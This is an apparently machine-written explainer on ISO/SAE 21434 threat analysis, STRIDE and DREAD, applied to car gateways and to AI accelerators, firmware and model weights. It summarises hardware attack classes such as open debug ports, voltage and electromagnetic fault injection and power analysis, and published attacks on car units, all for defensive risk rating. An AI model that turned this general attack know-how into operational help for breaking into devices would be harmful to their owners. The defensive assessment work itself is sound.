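# Threat analysis and risk assessment for AI hardware, firmware and model weights

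## The methods and the AI stack they are applied to

Engineers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to decide which attacks on a product they need to defend against and which they can accept. They list what is worth protecting in the product, work out the harm that would follow if an attacker compromised it, estimate how hard the attack would be, and combine harm and difficulty into a risk value. A widely used version comes from the car industry standard ISO/SAE 21434, which divides the procedure into seven activities. Engineers often also use two older aids from Microsoft, STRIDE and DREAD. STRIDE sorts threats into six kinds, so that an analyst is less likely to forget one, and DREAD scores each threat out of ten.

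These methods were designed for cars and office software. A company that runs a large AI model has other things to protect: the specialised chips that run the model, the firmware (the stored software that starts and controls a device), and the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). Some parts of the methods apply to these unchanged. Other parts give odd results, and two of the methods give conflicting results for the theft of a single signing key.

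### What the standard is for

ISO, the international standards body, and SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, published the standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, in August 2021. It replaced an SAE guideline from 2016. It covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, from first concept to decommissioning, and gives carmakers and their suppliers a shared vocabulary. It does not prescribe any particular technology. It considers only harm to road users and excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, and both limits matter for AI.

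The standard is voluntary, but it matters mainly because UN Regulation No. 155 requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval, the permission a manufacturer needs to sell a new type of vehicle. Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer must consider. Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that several of these concern hardware: the extraction of cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development, and manipulation of the electronics. According to the dates in VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

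UN Regulation 155 doesn't oblige anyone to follow ISO/SAE 21434, but the UN's interpretation document for the regulation refers to the standard. Mackay (2021), in slides for General Motors, noted that the draft had an annex matching the regulation's requirements to the standard. ISO describes the standard as not legally mandatory but increasingly a de facto requirement.

The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is still current. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, reported that the joint working group, which he co-convenes, had settled the main questions in November 2025 and expected to start writing in 2026, with three years or more of work ahead. Omnex (2026), a training company, puts publication in the second quarter of 2029, which fits that estimate, but its blog is weak evidence for a date. The group has decided to keep the scope and structure.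 The standard will still exclude external systems and will refer to other standards instead. The group also plans more guidance on how to run a TARA, including at least two worked examples so that readers don't treat a single one as a blueprint.

A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is further along. It covers cybersecurity assurance levels, which scale how thoroughly a company carries out its security work, and targeted attack feasibility, which states how hard an attack should be once the defences are in place. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2025) expected it to be published in early 2026, but DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a draft in July 2026 (*Road vehicles*, 2026).

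### Seven activities, from asset to treatment

Before the analysis starts, the team defines the item, which is the component or set of components under analysis, and states its boundary. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, the definition also includes the item's functions, a preliminary architecture, and assumptions, for example that messages are encrypted in transit. The standard's worked example is a headlamp system that switches the lamps on and off at the driver's request and drops from high beam to low beam when a camera detects an oncoming car. A gateway, the unit that controls traffic between a car's internal networks, connects the system to a navigation unit with a Bluetooth interface. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*,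 work through this example from asset to risk value.

The team first identifies the assets, which are anything whose confidentiality, integrity or availability is worth protecting, and records which of these properties matter for each one. It then describes the harm that would follow from losing each property, called a damage scenario. In the headlamp system, one asset is the message that requests the lamp, and the property that matters is its integrity. The damage scenario is that the car hits a tree because its lamps went out while the driver was travelling at medium speed at night.

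A threat scenario gives the cause by stating which property of which asset an attacker compromises, and how. In this example, a forged signal destroys the integrity of the lamp request. Breier and Hou add that a threat scenario should read "confidentiality of the diagnostic key is lost" and never "someone performs power analysis", because power analysis is only one of several ways to get the key. Techniques belong in the attack path, which comes two activities later.

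Next, the team rates impact, considering only the damage scenario. It rates the harm in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety ratings come from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for accidental failures. A team may add other categories if it can justify them, and anyone who applies the method to an AI company will need to do so, because the theft of a model does not injure road users. The collision with the tree has a severe safety impact. A second damage scenario, in which the headlamp sticks on low beam, has a moderate operational impact.

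In the attack path analysis, the team works out the steps by which an attacker could bring about the threat scenario. The forged lamp request takes four steps: the attacker compromises the navigation unit over Bluetooth, the navigation unit sends malicious signals, the gateway forwards them, and the signals switch off the lamp. Analysts often draw such paths as an attack tree. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Weiss's threat logic trees of 1991. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, which is split into sub-goals, down to actions simple enough to estimate. The attacker must achieve every sub-goal under an AND node, but only one under an OR node.

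The tree also gives a way to combine ratings. In EVITA, an earlier research project on the security of in-car networks, an OR node takes the rating of its easiest branch and an AND node takes the rating of its hardest. The AND rule reasonably treats a path with one hard step as hard, but it rates a path with five moderately difficult steps as no harder than a single such step, even though each step takes the attacker time. Breier and Hou avoid this problem by rating the time, skill and equipment that the complete path requires.

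Attack feasibility rates how easily an attacker can carry out an attack path, on four levels from very low to high. The standard leaves the method open and offers three examples in its Annex G. One uses only the exploitability part of CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, and another uses only the attacker's distance from the target. The third, attack potential, adds up points for five factors. It derives from ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating the security of IT products, and ISO/IEC (2026) recently published a new edition of that method. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values.

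| Factor | What it measures | Levels and points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find a weakness, develop the attack and apply it | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; over 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Skill and experience of the attacker | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | How closely the owner guards the information the attack needs | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
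| Window of opportunity | Kind and duration of access | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Tools the attack needs | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

The sum then gives the rating.

| Sum of points | 0–13 | 14–19 | 20–24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack feasibility | High | Medium | Low | Very low |

A higher score means a more difficult attack and so a lower feasibility, which confuses newcomers. The scale is also uneven. An attack that takes five weeks scores 13 points more than one that takes four, enough to move a path from high to low without any change in the other factors. EVITA gave 10 points for the same time level where Annex G gives 17, so the two tables can put the same attack in different bands. Everything from 25 points to the maximum of 57 counts as very low, although an attack worth 57 points would need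 over six months, multiple experts, strictly confidential information and several purpose-built tools.

Risk value determination brings impact and feasibility together in a number from 1 to 5. The team may use a formula or a matrix, and the standard gives this matrix as an example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
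| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged lamp request has medium feasibility and severe impact, so its risk value is 4. The stuck low beam has low feasibility and moderate impact, so its risk value is 2. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility among them, on the assumption that an attacker will choose the easiest path.

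Neither this matrix nor the point table is a requirement. The final draft that ISO/SAE put to the vote in 2021 labels the annexes with the impact guidelines, the feasibility guidelines and the headlamp example as informative, which means that a company may use something else. The choice can change the result. When Marques and colleagues took their inputs from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, the forged lamp request came out at 3 instead of the standard's 4. Their matrix suggests that the difference came from the severity rating, although they attribute it to their way of calculating feasibility. They replaced the severity of the collision with the catalogue's typical severity for the Bluetooth attack, which is "high", the second of five levels. Had they kept the top level, as the standard's example does, the same feasibility would have produced a 4. With any scoring system, it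 is easy to rate the harm an attack does in a particular product by the general severity of the technique, which is a poor guide to it.

The last activity is the risk treatment decision. A company can avoid a risk (for instance, by leaving out the function that creates it), reduce it with security controls, share it with a partner or an insurer, or retain it. A company that shares a risk, or retains it based on an assumption, records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim and can keep checking whether they still hold.

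### STRIDE and DREAD

The standard requires a team to find threat scenarios but lets it choose the method. Many teams use STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg proposed in an internal Microsoft memo in 1999. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which violates one security property.

| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else |
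| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data on disk, on a network or in memory |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action, honestly or not |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Giving information to someone with no right to it |
| Denial of service | Availability | Exhausting the resources that a service needs |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Letting someone do what they have no permission to do |

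Three of these properties are the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability of a TARA. Abouelnaga and Jakobs recommend adding the other three when a team uses STRIDE, and the standard's definition of a cybersecurity property allows them. The mapping is still imperfect. The headlamp example treats a spoofed signal as a loss of integrity, while the table above would link it to authentication. The choice of label matters little as long as the team lists the threat.

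Analysts usually apply STRIDE to a data-flow diagram, which shows the system as external entities (such as users), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that different people control or that have different privileges. For each element, the analyst asks which of the six threats could occur there. A process can be subject to all six, while a data flow is open mainly to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Flows that cross a trust boundary deserve the most scrutiny because there is the least reason to trust the data they carry.

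STRIDE produces a list without any ranking. DREAD, which also came out of Microsoft a few years later, supplies one. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc described it in the second edition of their book *Writing Secure Code*. The analyst scores a threat from 1 to 10 on five questions and takes the mean:

DREAD = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

In DREAD, damage is the harm that a successful attack does, and affected users is the share of users whom it reaches. Reproducibility is how reliably the attack works when someone repeats it. Exploitability is how little effort the attack takes, and a 10 means that a beginner could do it in minutes. Discoverability is how easily an attacker would find the weakness. A higher score means greater risk on all five factors, unlike in the attack-potential table. Critics object that two analysts seldom arrive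 at the same numbers, but DREAD is still used because it takes five minutes and needs no tables.

### The layers of an AI system

An AI system in a data centre is a stack of hardware and software in which each layer relies on the ones beneath it. The bottom layer is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning. It is usually a graphics processor, or GPU, which multiplies large tables of numbers much faster than an ordinary processor can. Like a control unit in a car, it starts from a small boot program that the manufacturer fixes in the chip, and it has debug and test connections that engineers need during development but that an attacker could use if they were left open.

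The accelerator works on data in its own memory, which in most data-centre accelerators is in the same package as the processor. The memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. While an AI model is running, this memory holds the model's weights, the text that users have sent and the intermediate results of the calculation.

A server's accelerators, network cards and drives each run their own firmware. So does its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an operator restart or update the server remotely, even when its main processors are off. Firmware starts before the operating system and stays in place after a reinstall, so an attacker who controls it can be very hard to detect from the operating system or the software running on it.

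The host is the server that contains the accelerators. It has ordinary processors, an operating system and drivers that send work to the accelerators. In a cloud, it often also runs a hypervisor, which divides one machine among several customers. The serving software runs on top of the host. It loads the weights into the accelerators' memory, receives requests, groups them to keep the accelerators busy, and returns the answers. It is also the layer that most outsiders can reach, since every request to the model passes through it.

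The weights are files, which for a large model total hundreds of gigabytes or more. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the owner can't recall the copy. Their integrity matters as much as their confidentiality, because changing a few numbers can alter what the model does without causing a crash or an error message. Automotive threat analysis already covers such assets. Breier and Hou list proprietary models whose confidentiality has financial value among the assets of a vehicle component. They also note that side channels, which leak information through a chip's timing, power use or radiation, can reveal a model's parameters.

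The training pipeline comes before everything else in time. It consists of the data, code, people and machines used to produce the weights, and it runs on its own accelerators, firmware and hosts. Damage at this stage ends up in the weights, and a signature on the finished file won't reveal it because the signature covers the damaged version.

A method that starts by drawing a boundary around an item is awkward to apply to this stack. One company designs the accelerator, a second builds the server, a third may operate the data centre and a fourth may own the weights, and none of them sees the whole stack. The standard partly addresses this with what it calls out-of-context development, in which a supplier builds a component without knowing where it will be used and writes down the security requirements it assumes. ISO/SAE's example is a processing unit for use in different items, which describes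 an accelerator. The chip designer can run a TARA on the accelerator alone, as long as customers later check whether its assumptions hold in their data centres. Krzeszewski writes that the second edition needs better guidance for this situation, in which a supplier has only partial information.

### A stolen signing key, rated three ways

An accelerator should run only firmware that its manufacturer has approved. To ensure this, the manufacturer signs every release with a private key, and each chip holds the matching public key or a fingerprint of it. When the chip starts, its boot program checks the signature and refuses firmware that fails the check. If someone steals the private key, they can sign their own firmware, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it.

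The first problem in a TARA of this theft is where to draw the item's boundary, because the private key is stored on a server at the manufacturer and the standard leaves back-end servers out of scope. An analyst who draws the item around the accelerator alone would include the public key and the boot program but miss the private key, which is the asset that matters most. This analysis therefore assumes a wider item that contains the signing server, the update route and the chips. The asset is the private key, and the property to protect is its confidentiality. The damage scenario is malicious firmware on the accelerators of many customers, where it could read out weights, corrupt calculations or disable the machines.

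The ratings that follow are illustrations and come from no published assessment. They assume that one key covers a whole generation of accelerators, that the attackers are outsiders without help from an employee, and that they have a way to deliver the firmware once they have signed it. On those assumptions the impact is severe, for financial and operational reasons. The attack potential looks like this:

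| Factor | Assumed level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months, to get from the office network to the signing server | 17 |
| Specialist expertise | Multiple experts, in network intrusion and in firmware | 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Restricted: documents that the manufacturer shares only with partners | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult: few routes in, and staff who watch them | 10 |
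| Equipment | Standard computers | 0 |
| Sum | Very low feasibility | 38 |

Severe impact and very low feasibility meet in the matrix at a risk value of 2 out of 5.

STRIDE classifies the theft of the signing key as information disclosure, but the serious threats appear when the thief uses the key. Signed malicious firmware is spoofing, because the attacker passes for the manufacturer, and tampering, because the code on the chip is no longer the manufacturer's. It is also elevation of privilege, because the attacker's code runs beneath the operating system. Repudiation also applies, because the manufacturer can hardly prove that it did not sign a file with a valid signature. These categories don't measure how much the threat matters. Breier and Hou make the same observation about diagnostic keys in cars, where the disclosure of a key may have no effect on privacy but a major effect on safety.

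On the same assumptions, the theft might score 10 under DREAD for damage, 10 for affected users, and 10 for reproducibility, since a valid signature works every time. It might score only 2 for exploitability, because few groups could manage the break-in, and 3 for discoverability, because outsiders can see little of the signing server. The mean of these illustrative scores is 7 out of 10. A manufacturer that ranks its threats by DREAD would put the stolen key near the top of its list, while one that uses the matrix would put it near the bottom.

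The arithmetic explains most of the gap. DREAD averages its scores, so a high one can make up for a low one. Only exploitability and discoverability reflect how difficult the theft is, and if the analyst gave both the lowest possible score of 1, the result would still be 6.4. The matrix instead treats feasibility as a condition for the harm, so a very low feasibility rating keeps the risk value at 2 however bad the consequences are. It also doesn't distinguish between sums within that rating, so a sum of 25 would have produced the same 2 as a sum of 38.

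The methods also cover different stages of an attack. The attack-potential table measures the work of getting the key, while reproducibility in DREAD describes the time afterwards, when the thief can sign any number of files without further effort. DREAD also counts the victims, whereas the impact scale of a TARA ends at "severe", so an attack that ruins one large customer and an attack that ruins all of them can get the same rating. For a key that every chip of a generation trusts, that rating leaves out important information.

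The risk value of 2 applies to only one attack path, so it doesn't show that DREAD is the better guide. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the thief is an employee who helps to run the signing server. This person needs a week at most (1 point), is proficient (3), relies on strictly confidential knowledge (11), has easy access (1) and uses standard equipment (0). The sum is 16, which makes the feasibility medium and the risk value 4. Since the easiest path counts, the whole threat scenario now has a risk value of 4. The DREAD score changes little. If exploitability rises from 2 to 6 and the other scores stay the same, the mean goes from 7 to 7.8.

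The same difference between the two methods appears when they are used to compare treatments. If the manufacturer requires two people to approve each signature, the dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and the rating for window of opportunity becomes "difficult". The sum rises from 16 to 25, and the risk value falls back to 2. If the manufacturer instead gives every product line its own key, a thief who steals one key reaches fewer customers. On the outsider's path, the DREAD score would drop from 7 to 5.8 if the rating for affected users fell from 10 to 4. The TARA risk value would stay at 2, because the theft is as hard as before and the harm to the customers who remain exposed is still severe.

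## How the automotive standard rates physical attacks on a car gateway

The outsider and the dishonest employee in the signing-key example both attacked a server. An attacker can also buy, borrow or steal the product and work on its chips directly. In one kind of side-channel attack, they measure a chip's power use while it encrypts and work out the key from the measurements. In fault injection, they briefly disturb the chip with a dip in the supply voltage or an electromagnetic pulse, so that it skips an instruction or accepts a wrong password. The simplest method is to read the memory through a debug port left open after development.

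Annex G gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility. Breier and Hou show that two of them, based on the attack vector and on CVSS, always give a physical attack the lowest rating. The third, based on attack potential, can give the same attack any rating, depending on who the analyst assumes will carry it out. Neither result is much evidence of how well the chip resists the attack.

### Very low by construction

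In the attack-vector approach, feasibility depends only on where the attacker has to be, not on the asset or the quality of the chip. It is high for an attack over a network, medium from an adjacent position (within radio range, for example), low for local access and very low for physical access.

The CVSS-based approach looks more discriminating, because it multiplies four weights:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

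V is the weight for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges that the attacker needs beforehand, and U for whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. A larger E means an easier attack, and the example thresholds put everything up to 1.05 in the very low band. In version 3.1 of CVSS, which Breier and Hou use, V is 0.20 for physical access. The other weights are largest when the attack is simple and needs neither privileges nor a user's help. The easiest possible physical attack therefore reaches

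E = 8.22 · 0.20 · 0.77 · 0.85 · 0.85 ≈ 0.91

which is still below 1.05. A more typical hardware attack, with high complexity, comes out at 0.52. For comparison, E can reach 2.52 for local access and 3.89 over a network.

In the standard's example matrix, very low feasibility produces a risk value of 1 for a major impact and 2 for a severe one. So if the impact is the same, a key that every car of a type shares and that can be reached through an open debug port gets the same risk value as a key inside an evaluated security chip. Giving physical access a low weight makes less sense for a car than for a server in a locked room, because a car stands unattended on the street, passes through several workshops, changes owners and may end up as spare parts.

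### One attack, four ratings

The attack-potential approach, which adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, has no such ceiling. To test it, Breier and Hou rated four hardware attacks on chips without specific countermeasures. They rated each attack for a first attacker, who develops it, and for a follower, who repeats it after publication.

| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower in a workshop | Follower without permission |
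|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Voltage fault on an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Power analysis of an unprotected cipher | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Electromagnetic fault on a boot or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic fault attack can get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's circumstances. A first attacker needs up to six months (17 points), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 27. Once somebody has published the procedure, a follower with the same skill and equipment needs only up to a week (1 point), and the total falls to 11. Limited access in a workshop adds 4 points, for a total of 15. A stranger who would have to remove the unit from someone else's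 car and put it back unnoticed gets 10 points for access instead, for a total of 21. With a major impact, the risk value of this attack on the same chip ranges from 1 to 4.

Analysts can rate similar attacks very differently. *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems* (Pickford, Attale and colleagues, 2024) gives 31 points, well inside the very low feasibility band, to an attack by O'Flynn in which an electromagnetic pulse makes a control unit accept a wrong boot password. Breier and Hou's reference value for a follower who uses this kind of attack is 11. Both ratings include 6 points for expertise and 1 for time, so the 20-point gap comes from the other factors. Pickford and colleagues assumed confidential knowledge, difficult access and bespoke equipment, whereas Breier and Hou assume public knowledge, unlimited access and specialised equipment. The totals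 aren't strictly comparable, because Pickford and colleagues used a different time scale, on which 1 point covers up to a month.

They also interpreted elapsed time partly as the time since an attack was published, during which the manufacturer can fix the flaw. An attack that tampers with updates through a workshop's diagnostic device therefore gets 19 points for time and a very low rating, although its other factors add up to only 7. Breier and Hou treat publication as helping the attacker. A patch does stop others from repeating the attack, but it is better to record it as a control on the particular item than to assume that every old attack has become difficult. Some flaws, such as those in a chip's fixed boot program, can't be patched.

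The rules for certifying smart cards avoid part of this confusion by rating the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not do. The chip's resistance affects the attack-potential sum through time and equipment, but an analyst can't determine either from an architecture diagram. An analyst who enters "very low" is claiming that the chip resists well, even if no one has tested it.

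### Who has the device

Breier and Hou propose an extension that keeps the standard's impact scales, matrix and treatment options. It adds rules about which attackers a team must consider and what evidence the team needs before rating a hardware attack as difficult. The team starts by declaring which of five attacker profiles apply.

| Profile | Access to the component | Window of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
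| Owner or keeper | Own vehicle without a time limit; can buy spare units | Unlimited |
| Workshop | Authorised access for hours or days, with tools | Moderate |
| Unauthorised third party | Someone else's vehicle for minutes or hours | Difficult |
| Analyst with a donor unit | A unit of the same type, bought as a part and studied in a laboratory | Unlimited |
| Remote attacker who can run code | No physical access; only what software can reach | Depends on the network |

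The car's owner can also be an attacker. An owner who defeats a speed limiter puts others at risk, and one who winds back the odometer cheats the next buyer. Owners are easy to overlook because the standard rates harm to road users, and people rarely attack themselves. The analyst with a donor unit matters whenever all units contain the same secret, because this attacker can get it from any unit without touching a victim's car. The same reasoning applies to an AI accelerator that anyone can buy.

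For every control unit, the team also has to list the keys and note which ones are shared between units. It has to list the decisions on which other protections depend, such as whether to accept an update, and check whether the debug and programming ports are closed in the production version. This work costs little compared with a specialist hardware test.

### Dealing with the easiest path first

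Paying a laboratory to test a cipher is of little use if anyone can read the key through an open port. Breier and Hou turn this into a rule they call path dominance. One attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage scenarios and needs no higher level on any of the five attack-potential factors. The rule depends only on the order of the levels, so the team can apply it before assigning any points, and the uneven scale in Annex G doesn't affect it. If the team rates a threat scenario by its easiest path, a dominated path can't raise the risk as long as the path that dominates it exists.

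Breier and Hou call dominance remediable when the team can remove the easier path. If the team closes an open debug port, for instance, it must then reassess power analysis, which may have become the easiest way to the key. Dominance is inherent when the easier path exists and no control within the item would remove it. For example, if a fault attack can only make a control unit restart, an attacker with access to the same part of the car's network could cause the same loss of service by flooding the network with messages. That weakness is in the network protocol, so the team can set the fault attack aside.

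Inherent dominance justifies ignoring an attack only if an easier attack has the same consequences. It is a more careful version of a common argument for dismissing hardware attacks, which is that someone with physical access could do worse anyway. For example, an attack that reveals a key can't be ignored just because flooding the network is easier, since flooding doesn't reveal the key.

### No credit without evidence

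For the remaining paths, the team decides what kind of evidence must support a claim that the hardware resists attack. Breier and Hou define three levels of evidence. At H0, a recorded argument is enough. At H1, the team needs documents from an evaluation, and at H2 it needs test results it can review itself.

A path is at level H0 if it is inherently dominated or isn't exposed. A path is exposed when at least one of the declared attackers could obtain a unit, trigger the sensitive operation and use the result. For any other path, the level depends on the impact and on how far the result reaches.

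| Impact | Result confined to one unit | Result reaches other units or defeats a trust anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | H0 | H0 |
| Moderate | H0 | H1 |
| Major or severe | H1 | H2 |

A trust anchor is a decision that other protections depend on, such as the check that lets only approved firmware start. H1 becomes H2 if someone has already published an attack on the same component family in a comparable configuration. The table deliberately omits attack feasibility because that is the quantity in dispute. Organisations can adjust the defaults. A severe impact confined to one car requires only documents, on the reasoning that the attacker must have had physical access to that car.

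For H1, an evaluation summary or certificate must cover the particular cipher or decision in the configuration the product uses. For H2, the tests must use hardware and firmware representative of production. A supplier's description of its countermeasures is not enough for either, because countermeasures can fail in ways their designers did not expect. Breier and Hou cite a parity check, meant to detect altered bits, that failed against laser faults because a laser typically flips several neighbouring bits at once. In another case, a method that shuffled operations to hide them from power analysis leaked information while generating the shuffled order.

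The team then rates each hardware step for a follower, unless evidence shows that every new unit requires the development work again. It uses the window of opportunity of the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the harm. It gives no points for secrecy if an attacker could recover the information from a donor unit. Until the required evidence is available, the team assumes the chip has no special resistance and uses the follower's values from the attack-potential comparison.

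With unlimited access, those values make all four attacks highly feasible, so an untested chip with a shared secret starts at "high". The CVSS-based approach starts at "very low", and no test could change that rating. The "high" rating may be equally wrong for a well-designed chip, but the supplier can correct it by providing test results.

### The gateway with an open port

Breier and Hou apply the method to a hypothetical gateway with a typical design. It connects the car's telematics unit, which communicates with the outside world, to the powertrain, chassis and body networks. It also authenticates safety-relevant messages, checks its firmware when it starts, and lets workshops run diagnostics through the car's diagnostic connector. The impact ratings are assumptions.

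A workshop tool gets privileged access to the gateway by proving that it holds a secret, which is stored in the gateway's firmware and is the same in every car of the type. The team checks the debug port on the production version for the first time and finds it open. An attacker can buy a gateway and read out the secret in a day with standard equipment and moderate skill. Under the attack-potential approach, this attack scores only 3 points, all for expertise, so its feasibility is high. With a major impact, the risk value is 4. The attack-vector and CVSS-based approaches both give a risk value of 1. According to Breier and Hou, organisations commonly treat risks with a value of 3 or more, so a company that used either of these approaches would have had no reason to close the port.

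Even with it closed, the attacker could still use a voltage fault to get past the read-out protection, or use power analysis on the software that encrypts with the secret. Nobody has tested the gateway against either attack, so each gets 8 points and the risk value remains 4. Instead of paying for two evaluations, the team replaces the shared secret with certificates, so that the gateway stores only a public key, which is useless to a thief. The gateway's certificate check then needs protection, so the team adds it to the list.

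| Target and attack | Impact | Evidence level | Points and feasibility | Risk by attack vector or CVSS | Risk with the extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared diagnostic secret, open debug port | Major | H2 | 3, high | 1 | 4 |
| Shared diagnostic secret, voltage fault or power analysis | Major | H2 | 8, high | 1 | 4 |
| Message keys unique to each car, power analysis | Severe | H1 | 27, very low | 2 | 2 |
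| Firmware check at start, fault injection | Severe | H2 | 11, high | 2 | 5 |
| Speed limiter, fault injection by the owner | Major | H2 | 11, high | 1 | 4 |

The risk value for the keys that authenticate messages depends heavily on one document, the supplier's evaluation summary. Each car has its own keys, which stay inside a hardware security module, a protected part of the chip for cryptography. The summary supports an attack time of up to six months for an expert with specialised equipment, which gives a sum of 27 and a risk value of 2. Without the summary, the risk value would be 5. If the summary supported an attack time of only a month, the sum would be 14 and the risk value 4, because the score for attack time rises sharply after one month. The reviewer therefore has to check exactly what the laboratory tested and for how long.

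The method also lets the team leave some attacks out. Anyone who can reach the interior-light module can already send it commands over its unprotected connection, so a laboratory attack on the module would gain an attacker nothing more. This assumes that the module contains no shared secret, and the team records that assumption. The team also excludes attacks in which compromised software measures or disturbs the chip from within, because the gateway has no circuits that software could use to do this. If the company changes the chip, the team has to check whether that is still true.

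### Ten published attacks

To see whether the method would have called for evidence in real cases, Breier and Hou reviewed ten attacks on car components published between 2008 and 2025. In all ten, researchers worked on units they possessed, as an owner or an analyst with a donor unit would. In seven, they got in through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, two by using an accessible port and five by using a fault to defeat a check. In the other three, they recovered a key from a cryptographic computation through a side channel.

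In 2016, researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys from control units made for a group of car brands. They could then clone a remote control from a single intercepted radio signal. In 2018, another team needed about three days and 300,000 voltage faults to extract the complete firmware of an instrument cluster. Eight of the ten studies either defeated a trust anchor or exposed a secret or firmware shared by a whole class of units. In the other two, the number of cars affected depended on whether cars shared keys.

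Breier and Hou consider a major or severe impact plausible for theft or lasting unauthorised code. At that level of impact, their method requires test results for eight of the ten attacks and documents for the other two. The attack-vector and CVSS-based approaches rate all ten as very low. The comparison is good evidence against those ratings, because the attacks succeeded, but it is a weaker test of the new method. The method requires evidence for every exposed path with a major or severe impact unless something dominates it, and a successful attack on a unit in the researchers' hands already meets most of the conditions for exposure. Breier and Hou also derived their default values from published attacks, including several of these ten.

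They acknowledge that they chose the cases deliberately, so the count of seven out of ten doesn't indicate how common such attacks are. They included only successful attacks, so the review can't show whether the method demands costly tests of chips that would have resisted. They also haven't measured whether different analysts reach the same results with the method, which matters a great deal because disagreement between analysts was one of the problems they set out to solve. They plan to study the method with independent teams and apply it to a production TARA.

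### Assurance levels and feasibility targets

Annex E of the standard describes four cybersecurity assurance levels for setting how thorough security work should be. A team assigns a level to each of its cybersecurity goals based on the impact and the attack vector (Wooderson, 2025, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*). The requirements that follow from a goal inherit its level, and developers build each component to the highest level among its requirements.

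Using the attack vector brings back the problem with physical access. In Annex E's example, a physical attack gets level 1 for a moderate or major impact and level 2 for a severe one. The gateway's shared diagnostic secret, which is behind the open port, would get level 1 and therefore the least thorough work.

The levels depend on the attack vector because it is stable. Lightman (2025), in *Overview of PAS 8475*, explains that the levels should depend on stable factors because risk can change over time and a team assigns the levels early in development. But whether units share a key is also fairly stable in a design, so a team could use that instead of the attack vector for hardware attacks without making the level depend on the latest risk rating.

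The draft of ISO/SAE PAS 8475 reduces the four levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. A higher level can require more activities, greater depth, more formality or more independence from the people who did the work. In his slides on assurance levels, Wooderson proposes that a security assessment be optional at the lowest level. Someone from outside the team would carry it out at the middle level, and someone independent of the department at the highest. He also gives examples of how testing could scale, from checking the requirements to attempting an intrusion. One scale is hard to apply to every supplier because some methods, such as mathematical proofs of a chip design, make no sense for a complete vehicle.

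The same document introduces targeted attack feasibility. In Lightman's example, a carmaker orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and asks the supplier for defences that reduce the feasibility of attacks on the component's communication path to medium. The supplier can choose how to do this, and the carmaker doesn't have to reveal the architecture of the complete item.

A feasibility target for hardware attacks doesn't specify how the supplier must prove that it has met the target. Breier and Hou suggest using the evidence levels H0 to H2 to decide whether the supplier may document the chip's resistance or must demonstrate it in a test. If a carmaker asks for "low" feasibility and accepts the supplier's word, the claim moves from the carmaker's own analysis into a contract but remains unsupported.

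An independent evaluation could provide such evidence, and Wooderson asks whether assurance levels should be linked to schemes such as SESIP, which already covers secure microcontrollers and memories. Critics consider evaluations slow, expensive and hard to extend to a car's many different systems. But if a chip maker has its chip evaluated once, its customers can build on the result and share the cost.

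The specification is not yet available in final form, and Breier and Hou list it as under publication. Targeted attack feasibility is expected to appear only in an informative annex, so companies would not have to use it.

### Attacks that the car doesn't detect

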